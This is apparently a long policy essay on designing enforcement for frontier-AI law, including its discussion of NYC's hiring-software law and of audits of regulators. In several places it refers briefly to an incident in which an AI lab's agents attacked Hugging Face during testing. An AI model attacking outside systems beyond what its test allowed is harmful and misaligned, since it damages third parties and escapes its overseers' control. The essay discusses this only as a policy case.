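The federal government has already held back frontier models without a new agency. In June, export controls led Anthropic to temporarily disable its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. OpenAI made significant changes to its Sol model at the government's request before releasing it. Both companies called the government's moves excessive, according to a July Bloomberg report reprinted in Claims Journal as *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026).

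People outside the government could not easily tell what standard the companies had failed to meet. In August, Warner and four other Democratic senators complained of unpredictable oversight and opaque standards (Office of Senator Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). By then the administration had ordered a voluntary review of models before release. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the resulting system "de facto" licensing and notes that the administration had not published its framework by mid-October. Outsiders did not know which models it covered.

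These episodes weaken the claim that existing agencies are powerless, but they also show the drawback of using a power designed for something else. An export control can stop a foreigner from using a model, but it does not specify which tests Larkfield should run. A statute could require officials to publish their standards, explain their decisions and let a developer appeal. An existing department could follow such a statute as well as a new one could.

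### Whether to pool the experts

Tom Wheeler, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) from 2013 to 2017, argues in Brookings' *Artificial intelligence is another reason for a new digital agency* that separate decisions by existing regulators do not add up to a coherent policy. The main statute of one such regulator, the FTC, dates from 1914. Wheeler wants a single specialised agency whose properly paid experts would identify a risk, work out a code of behaviour with industry and penalise companies that broke it.

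Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson reject a new agency in R Street Institute's *The Problem with AI Licensing & an "FDA for Algorithms"*. They accept that understanding AI takes a common core of technical knowledge, but argue that deciding what to permit also requires knowing how people use it. The risks in transport or policing are unlike those in music or gaming. Transport officials already understand cars, the FDA understands medical devices, and both can order recalls. An agency responsible for every use of AI, they say, would become a "shadow legislator" for the whole economy.

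This argument is strong against Wheeler's broad agency but much weaker against a regulator that covers only frontier models. The same specialists can test whether a model breaks into a bank's network or a hospital's, and no transport or medical regulator has a reason to employ them. When an AI lab's agents attack a software company, the attack falls within no traditional sector. A sensible division would make one body responsible for severe risks from the models themselves and leave their everyday uses to sector regulators.

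The boundary would still cause disputes. If Larkfield's model gave dangerous advice through a medical app, the medical regulator might blame the model while the AI regulator blamed the app. The law could specify which agency leads in such cases and let the two share confidential files. The AI Now Institute recommends giving any new agency the power to share information this way, which would also spare companies duplicate investigations.

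A single regulator would be easier to hold responsible. After the attack on Hugging Face, state attorneys general, the FTC and the European Commission each examined parts of OpenAI's conduct, but no American agency had a duty to supervise the company's safety testing as a whole. If one had, and had missed the warning signs, Congress would have known which agency to question.

Having several enforcers also helps because one can act when another does not. California sued OpenAI while federal agencies were still gathering information. A coalition letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) therefore asks Congress for binding federal standards that leave states free to go further. Congress could create a single federal regulator without making it the only enforcer.

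### What the FDA's design would add

The FDA's power comes mainly from its control of the market. A drug company cannot sell a new medicine until the agency approves it, so the company must produce the evidence and bear the cost of delay. AI Now considers this approval requirement essential to the FDA's effectiveness, and notes that large technology companies can treat an ordinary fine as a cost of business. The FDA can also ban people from regulated work for misconduct such as falsifying records, and refuse imports that appear to break the rules.

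A rule requiring approval before a model is sold would not have covered the Hugging Face attack, which happened during testing. The FDA deals with the equivalent danger by requiring companies to submit a plan before they test most new drugs on people. They can start after 30 days unless the agency objects. An AI regulator could require the same notice before a developer gives an unreleased model hacking tools in a test with any route to the internet. Most proposals to approve models before release would not cover such a test.

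The comparison with medicines has limits because a trial can measure whether a pill lowers blood pressure, but a frontier model has thousands of possible uses. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, says there is "no settled science of frontier assessment". *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, similarly criticizes OpenAI's proposed federal framework because its most important audits and tests depend on methods that do not yet exist. An approval agency could refuse a model that clearly failed a hacking test, but it could not certify a model as safe in the way people expect of a medicine.

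Legislators would also have to decide which companies need approval. AI Now points out that if every company developing AI internally counted, Walmart would be an AI company. The state laws avoid this with thresholds for computing power. AI Now objects that a threshold based on size ignores how people use a system, which heavily affects how dangerous it is. Warner's July bill (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026) instead covers models that perform well, or could be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public safety. This addresses the danger more directly but is harder to apply, because someone has to test a model to know whether the law covers it.

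### Licences, delay and the courts

Wheeler supports a new agency but opposes licensing. In Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024), he draws on his time at the FCC, which oversees more than three million licences for using the airwaves. He says licensing there protected established companies, and that the industry gradually weakened the duties attached to the licences. He calls Altman's plan "two-thirds of the right idea" because he supports its proposals for standards and a regulator, but not for licences.

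He also compares freely available AI models to pirate radio. One unlicensed station that the FCC shut down was little more than a laptop and a transmitter in a Brooklyn attic. The comparison has become more relevant since he wrote it. Sebastian Raschka calculates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that the best model with downloadable weights, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed models in early December.

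An American licence would not stop a Chinese company from publishing such a model. It could still delay the most dangerous capabilities, including those in models that leading companies have not released, and give defenders time to fix weaknesses. But if the lead is only three months, a review lasting several months could use it all up.

R Street warns that companies update AI systems weekly or even daily, so a formal assessment might be obsolete before anyone finished it. As with recertification, the delay depends on which changes require a new assessment. If every update did, the 45 days in the Warner and Schatz bill would take up three-quarters of Larkfield's two-month release cycle.

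Creating an agency also takes time. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010, and the bureau opened a year later with many staff transferred from other agencies. In the same amount of time, Larkfield would release six new versions of its model to customers. An established department could start writing rules sooner, but it would have to recruit the same scarce specialists.

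Courts would then review any agency's decisions. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that courts must no longer defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. It had already required agencies to have clear authority from Congress for decisions of vast economic and political significance. AI Now recommends that the statute creating an AI agency expressly empower it to interpret ambiguities in the law and to resolve any major questions the law raises. The same rulings make it risky to apply an old statute to a new technology, so they are a stronger argument for a new law than against a new regulator.

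Regulatory capture is the hardest objection to answer. R Street argues that the risk is highest for an agency devoted to one industry, since the agency and the industry both benefit when nothing disrupts the established companies. AI Now, which is far more sympathetic to regulation, has a similar concern about funding. It cites an estimate that companies' fees pay for 65% of the FDA's work, and notes that the FDA negotiates with the industry over how to use those fees. With only five or six frontier developers, an AI regulator funded this way would depend heavily on each of them. But leaving the work to existing agencies would not remove the risk of capture, because the same few companies would lobby them too.

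### A self-regulator like FINRA

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private body that supervises American brokers. Brokers fund it, and almost all brokerage firms that deal with the public must join. It writes rules, inspects members and can fine or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises it.

On 14 July Demis Hassabis, who then led Google DeepMind, proposed a similar body for frontier AI. Companies would submit models up to 30 days before release to be tested for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Participation would be voluntary at first, then required for releasing a model in the United States. Three days later, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a government plan along these lines. Altman and Elon Musk, who rarely agree, both praised Hassabis's proposal.

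Industry funding could solve the salary problem, and companies might share technical information more readily with people they regard as colleagues. The risk is that the companies would write rules they already meet. The Council on Foreign Relations compares the arrangement to credit ratings before 2008, when companies paid the agencies that rated their debt. It proposes that neutral funders pay for writing the safety standards, while industry pays only for shared testing equipment.

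FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, so it can expel one without losing much of its income or expertise. An AI body with six equal members would lose a sixth of its budget if it expelled one. It would also have early access to every leading model, which would make it a very valuable target for spies.

Public supervision of a self-regulator would still require public experts. In 2024 a federal appeals court found that FINRA probably could not use its fast procedure to expel a firm before the SEC could review the decision. If a similar body blocked Larkfield's model, its decision might need the same kind of review, and the SEC's staff specialize in securities rather than biological weapons. *Financial Crises Teach Us* (Steele, 2026) argues that self-regulators can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight. Testing models and developing methods would fit that role, but a public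 authority should decide whether to block a release.

### What other governments chose

The European Union split enforcement between the AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, and national authorities, which supervise most finished AI systems. Member states had to name their authorities by 2 August 2025, and many were late.

Creating a new body does not seem to explain the delay. Spain set up a dedicated AI agency in 2023, before the AI Act became law. Germany chose its existing network regulator, but its cabinet did not approve the draft law appointing it until February 2026. Political disputes over which body gets the job can delay an existing agency too. Because the EU has a central office for frontier models, it did not need 27 separate appointments for them, which suggests that one federal body would be easier to start than a system relying on every state.

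China gave the task to its existing internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration. Since August 2023, companies offering the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion have had to complete a security assessment and file with the authorities. The regulator cleared the first services within weeks, and 346 had completed the process by the end of March 2025. This is good evidence that an established agency can run checks before release. But an agency given a new job may look mainly for the dangers it already knows. The official testing standard concentrates heavily on a model's output, including political content, and the filing rules don't cover models used only inside a company.

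South Korea relies on its science ministry to enforce its AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026. The ministry will not impose fines during a grace period of at least a year, and the maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000. Using an existing ministry therefore did not bring immediate or strong penalties. The grace period gives companies time to learn the rules, but even after it ends, Larkfield could save far more than $20,000 by skipping a test.

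Britain leaves enforcement to the regulators of each sector and has put much of its technical expertise in the AI Security Institute. The institute says it has more than 100 technical staff, many more than the AI Office's safety team, and it has tested several of the most capable models. Britain has shown that a government can recruit people who understand frontier models without first creating a regulator. But the institute has no power to enforce its findings, and developers give it access voluntarily, so it could do nothing if Larkfield refused.

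None of these systems has operated long enough to show which prevents the most harm. But they show that a government can act quickly without creating a new office, and that a new office may still lack strong powers.

### Registering frontier models first

Registration is a much cheaper first step. A developer tells the government that a model exists, who controls it and how to reach the people responsible. Officials do not have to judge whether the model is safe. If five developers each registered six versions a year, a handful of people could manage the 30 entries.

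The FRONTIER Act would create the first federal registry of large frontier developers. The registry would be public and would require developers to disclose their owners, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*. This would answer AI Now's objection that nobody knows the boundaries of the AI market until companies have to declare themselves. But a list of developers would not show how many models each one has.

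Another bill, apparently Warner's from July, would require developers to register the models before putting them into commerce, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*. That would still miss an experimental model used only by the developer's staff. A law could require developers to report models earlier. President Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Developers in the EU must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting its computing threshold, or of learning that they will meet it.

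A useful entry for Larkfield might include the training start date, the computing power used, the locations of the weights, the planned release date and a fingerprint of each released version. Some of this should stay confidential, because publishing the locations of the weights would help thieves. Officials could check the declared computing power against data centre records.

Registration would let inspectors know which models exist and when to visit. It does not make a model safe, since a developer could register on time and still skip every test. The law should make registration automatic once a developer supplies the required facts, so that the register does not become an unofficial licence.

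### What requires a new body

Much of what supporters want from a new agency requires something else:

| Task | What is missing in the United States | Does it need a new body? |
|---|---|---|
| Test models well | Money, staff and better methods | No |
| Register developers and models | A federal statute and a few staff | No |
| Demand test records and enter offices | A statute | No |
| Hold back a model that fails a required test | A statute, with staff able to judge the results | No |
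| Fine a company in proportion to its size | A statute | No |
| Share evidence between agencies | An agreement, and a statute where secrecy rules prevent it | A coordinating group may be enough |
| Keep safety enforcement separate from promoting the industry | A law that separates the two jobs | Probably |

The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation could take on much of the testing. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick created it within his department without a law establishing it, according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. A later secretary could presumably reorganise it just as easily. In June a House committee advanced a bill to give it a legal basis, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

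A legal basis alone would not let the centre stop a release. Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that the FRONTIER Act would leave the decision to release a model to its developer, even when the model posed a serious threat. Like the June draft, the bill would override state laws well before its private audits were ready. Congress could avoid this gap by keeping state laws in force until the federal system was working.

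The best reason for a separate agency is that the Commerce Department also has the job of helping American companies grow. The Atomic Energy Commission likewise both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety until 1974, when Congress split it up and gave the safety work to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Critics had argued that the promotional work weakened the regulation. An AI office inside the Commerce Department could face the same pressure whenever delaying a release threatened an American company's lead over China.

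Congress can act before deciding whether AI needs a new enforcement agency. It could require developers to register frontier models now, and give the existing centre a basis in statute, a larger budget, and the power to demand evidence and hold back a model that fails a required test. If commercial decisions then began to override safety decisions, Congress could move the same staff and powers into an independent regulator, as it did with nuclear safety. This would protect the public sooner than waiting for a new agency, provided the first law gave the centre real powers and did not cancel the states' powers in the meantime.

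## Who checks the enforcement agencies

An enforcement agency can do too little, for example by ignoring a credible report that a developer skipped a safety test. It can also do too much, by fining a company without good evidence or leaking the company's secrets. These failures need different checks. A company can challenge a fine in court, but when an agency fails to act, the people in danger usually don't know that anything went wrong, so someone else has to notice the failure.

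### New York City's law on hiring software

The fullest case of weak enforcement in AI law is New York City's Local Law 144, which covers software that scores or ranks job applicants. The law deals with discrimination rather than severe harm, but like the Illinois frontier law, it relies on private auditors and on documents that companies publish about themselves.

The city began enforcing the law in July 2023. Under the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), an employer may use such software only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The auditor compares how often the software selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. If it passes 50% of men and 40% of women, for example, the ratio for women is 0.8. The employer must publish a summary of the results and notify applicants who live in the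 city, but it may keep using software that does badly in the audit. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

The law applies only if the software "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement, for instance because its score counts for more than any other factor. Employers decide for themselves whether their use of it meets this test. Two companies could use identical software and only one would need an audit.

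In autumn 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers for the required documents. *Null Compliance* (2024), the resulting study, reported finding 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The other employers may have broken the law, but they may also have used no such software or decided that the law did not cover theirs. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The researchers coined the term "null compliance" for this problem, in which outsiders can count the employers that post the documents but cannot tell how many of the others are breaking the law.

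The published results looked suspiciously good. Only nine of 386 ratios were below 0.8, the level at which American regulators often suspect discrimination. In a companion study, auditors said that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. An employer with a bad result may prefer risking a city fine to publishing evidence that could be used in a discrimination lawsuit.

The department responsible for the law mostly waited for complaints. Its commissioner at the time, Mayuga (2025), told the City Council in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* that few had arrived. She also said the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the work.

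The department that enforces New York City's AI hiring law reviewed 32 companies on its own initiative and found one problem. Staff of the New York State Comptroller, an elected official who audits public bodies, then checked the same 32 companies and found at least 17 potential violations, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). In the audit, published in December 2025, the comptroller called the city's enforcement ineffective.

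The department also took its 32 companies from lists of employers that had already published an audit, Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Those were the wrong lists to search, because an employer that ignored the law completely could not have been on them.

The city's technology office had agreed to help the department assess hiring software, but the department did not consistently ask for that help (Cunningham and Witt, 2026, *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*). Lack of expertise therefore does not fully explain the missed violations.

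### Why so few people complained

To test whether the low number of complaints meant that employers were obeying the law, the state auditors called 311, the city's helpline, and tried to complain about hiring software. Three-quarters of their calls never reached the department, and the helpline told one caller to take the complaint to the employer.

Better call routing would have solved only part of the problem. The department asks complainants for the name and type of the software. An applicant who got no notice from the employer would not know this, or even that software had scored the application. Employers that sent no notice were therefore the least likely to face a complaint. Larkfield, the invented AI developer, has the same advantage because outsiders don't know that it skipped its break-in test.

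The city replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and that it relied mainly on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted 10 of the audit's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to track complaints properly, consult the technology office and examine hiring software more closely. But it declined to study why so few people complained, to set up a process for finding violations without complaints, or to fully investigate the potential violations the auditors had found.

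The city was short of money, but its confidence that violations were rare was unjustified. It had barely looked for them, and it had missed most of the potential violations at the companies it did check. *Null Compliance* says the law gives the department no power to investigate proactively, while the state auditors concluded that proactive enforcement was allowed. Either way, officials needed no special power to read audits that employers had already published.

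The department has since become more active. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a larger budget, more staff and a new research division under Sam Levine, who became commissioner this year. In February the department inspected employment agencies across the city and sent notices to more than 270 businesses, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *DCWP Takes Action to Protect Job Seekers* (2026). The department can clearly look for violations without waiting for complaints, but it is less certain whether it will do so for hiring software. In *Testimony of Commissioner Samuel A.A. Levine* (May 2026), Levine described action against more than a dozen companies but did not mention Local Law 144.

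### Checks on an agency that does too little

The state audit was useful because its staff repeated the city's work instead of relying on the city's account of it. Public auditors could do the same for an AI agency by choosing ten cases that it closed without finding a breach and asking independent engineers to examine the same test records.

Auditors usually can't force an agency to change, but they can return to check whether it has. The New York City Comptroller found that a commission responsible for checking city agencies' employment practices had failed to audit 27 of them. When the Comptroller followed up, the commission had audited all 27 and carried out all three of the Comptroller's recommendations, including two it had disagreed with.

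The European Court of Auditors could audit the AI Office. The AI Act, as passed in 2024, requires the European Commission to evaluate the AI Office by August 2028, but the office is part of the Commission, so that evaluation is no substitute for an outside audit.

**Legislative hearings.** Legislators can question officials in public and give an agency more money. But officials can report only what their agency has measured. Mayuga accurately told the City Council that few complaints had arrived, but the council could not tell from this that the helpline was losing them. Legislators learn more if they also invite people from outside the agency. Levine spoke at a council hearing on AI in October 2026, as did former researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026).

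Under the EU's data protection law, people who complain to an authority can go to court if they hear nothing about the progress or outcome within three months. The AI Act sets no similar deadline for complaints to the AI Office. A duty to answer with reasons within 90 days would make it harder for officials to ignore a well-founded complaint. It would also take staff time, so legislators could limit it to complaints that include evidence.

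American courts rarely force an agency to enforce a law. In Heckler v. Chaney (1985), the Supreme Court held that courts generally cannot review a federal agency's decision not to take enforcement action. In 2004 it added that courts can order an agency to act only if the law requires a specific action. A court is therefore much more able to enforce a statute saying that an agency "must inspect every large developer each year" than one saying that it "may" inspect developers, provided that somebody has the right to sue.

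### Checks on an agency that does too much

Relying on complaints can also make enforcement too harsh on some people. According to a press release reprinted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), a 2025 city audit found that New York's buildings department relied too heavily on anonymous complaints, which contributed to high fines for homeowners in Black and Hispanic neighbourhoods. An AI agency that acted only on complaints could similarly focus its investigations on the developers whose rivals complained most.

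**Judicial review.** A court can check whether an agency had the power to act, followed the required procedure and had enough evidence. In 2018 the European Commission fined the chip maker Qualcomm €997 million in a competition case. An EU court cancelled the fine in 2022, partly because the Commission had not kept proper records of its meetings with other companies. Those records might have helped Qualcomm defend itself. The AI Office could make the same mistake, since it prefers to start with informal talks.

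Court cases can be very slow. The European Commission fined Intel €1.06 billion in 2009, and the EU's highest court did not confirm the cancellation of that fine until 2024. A fined company can wait for a refund, but a developer forced to withdraw a model might lose its customers long before it won. Courts therefore need to be able to suspend an order quickly if the agency's case looks weak. They also need to consider what the model might do while the order is suspended.

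In 2024, the Supreme Court gave American companies another protection by ruling that the Securities and Exchange Commission must take fraud cases to a jury trial if it seeks fines. A federal AI agency might face the same requirement if it tried to fine a developer for lying about safety. This would protect innocent developers but also delay penalties for guilty ones.

**Rights of defence.** A company should be able to see the evidence against it and reply before an agency decides, as developers can under Article 94 of the AI Act. It should also be able to find out in advance what the law prohibits. New York City's consumer department must write a rule before it can challenge an "unconscionable" business practice, according to WilmerHale. A bill introduced in November would let it act faster. Writing rules first gives companies fair warning, but a harmful practice can continue while officials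 draft them. An AI law could require an agency to write rules first in ordinary cases and allow it to issue temporary orders in emergencies.

Agencies should also treat companies consistently. Christoph notes that the European Commission has told developers that haven't signed its code of practice to expect more requests for information. The Commission has good reason to ask them for more, because it knows less about how they comply, but the requests could become a punishment for refusing to sign a voluntary document. If the Commission published how many requests it sent to signatories and non-signatories, outsiders could at least see any difference and ask for an explanation.

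**Confidentiality.** Officials may see information that could help a developer's rivals or be dangerous if criminals obtained it. The AI Act requires them to protect it, and American federal employees can go to prison for disclosing trade secrets without authorisation. Secrecy can hide poor enforcement, so public auditors should be able to read the same files under the same restrictions. Congress has let its auditors examine federal bank supervisors since 1978, with limits on what the auditors may reveal about individual banks.

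**Limits on political direction.** Voters can reasonably expect an election to change an agency's priorities. Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) describes how the city's consumer department became more aggressive after Mayor Zohran Mamdani's election. The danger is that politicians will tell officials to spare a friendly company or pursue one that criticizes them.

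The two main authorities investigating OpenAI and Anthropic are close to politicians. The chair of the Federal Trade Commission is also a vice chair of President Trump's AI task force, and politicians lead the European Commission, which includes the AI Office. These ties would make interference easier, though they don't show that anyone has interfered. German law requires the economics ministry to publish any general instructions it gives the competition authority. An AI law could copy this rule and forbid instructions about individual developers.

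### How companies could capture an AI agency

Critics of a new AI agency see regulatory capture as one of its main dangers. Even without bribery, officials may favor a developer because they hope to work for it, rely on its engineers to explain its models, or depend on its fees for their salaries.

People already move between governments and AI companies. Paul Christiano, who had led a team at OpenAI, became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute in 2024. Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, joined Anthropic in 2025. Neither move is evidence of favouritism. The institute tested models but had no enforcement powers.

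Research is mixed on how enforcement is affected when officials later move to private employers. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann (2018) found that American patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. But Ed deHaan and colleagues (2015) found that government lawyers in securities cases generally enforced the law more aggressively if they later joined firms that defended companies. These lawyers may have wanted to show future employers their skill. An AI inspector could similarly favor a potential employer or enforce the law aggressively to impress one.

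An agency can require new staff to sell their shares in AI companies and keep them off cases involving their former employer for two years. It can also make departing inspectors wait before joining a developer they supervised, as some senior American bank examiners must wait a year before joining a bank they supervised.

Restricting when agency staff can join AI developers makes recruitment harder. Suppose an engineer earns $200,000 at the agency and could earn $1 million at a developer. A one-year ban on working for any developer could cost the engineer $1 million. If the agency kept paying the engineer's salary that year, the engineer would still lose $800,000, and the agency would spend $2 million a year if ten such people left each year. A ban that covered only the developers the engineer had supervised would cost much less. It would also be easier to justify than refusing to hire anyone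 from the industry, which would exclude many of the people who understand frontier models best.

An agency can depend less on companies' expertise by rerunning some of their tests itself and paying outside specialists to review difficult cases. It also has to make sure inspectors use this help, which New York City's consumer department did not do.

Fees are easier to deal with. Legislators can set them by a fixed formula, collect them through the treasury and approve the agency's budget for several years at a time. A developer then cannot threaten to withhold money during an investigation. The agency should not keep the fines it collects, because that would give it a financial reason to impose too many.

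### What an agency should publish about its own work

How an agency measures its performance can affect which laws it enforces. In his May testimony, Levine said that his department had secured nearly $10 million for New Yorkers in the mayor's first 100 days. Money secured is a reasonable measure for unpaid wages. But Local Law 144 produces little or no money for job applicants, so an agency that judged itself this way would have little reason to enforce it. Money would be an even worse measure for AI safety, because the best result there is that nobody gets hurt.

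An AI enforcement agency should publish at least four figures every year. It could manipulate each of them:

| Figure | How the agency could game it | What would make this harder |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections | Make many short visits, or count letters as inspections | Report the staff days spent and whether inspectors examined records, staff or models |
| Breaches found | Look for trivial breaches, split one breach into several, or avoid looking so that the industry seems safe | Group breaches by severity and have outsiders recheck some inspections that found nothing |
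| Median days to correction | Start counting late, or accept a company's word that it has fixed the problem | Count from the first credible report until inspectors confirm the correction |
| Repeat breaches | Classify a second breach as a new type, or stop inspecting past offenders | Use fixed categories and report how many past offenders the agency inspected again |

The median correction time is particularly easy to distort. Suppose an agency corrects five late reports in 3, 4, 5, 5 and 6 days, while two skipped safety tests remain uncorrected after 200 and 300 days. The median for the closed cases is five days, and it is still five if the agency includes the two open cases at their current age. The agency should therefore report serious breaches separately and list how long each open case has lasted.

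These figures would also be hard to interpret with only five or six frontier developers. A rise from two breaches to four could mean that developers had become more careless or that inspectors had become better at finding breaches. The agency should explain such changes case by case, using a public register where one exists. It should also have auditors send test complaints through its reporting channels each year and publish how many reached an investigator.
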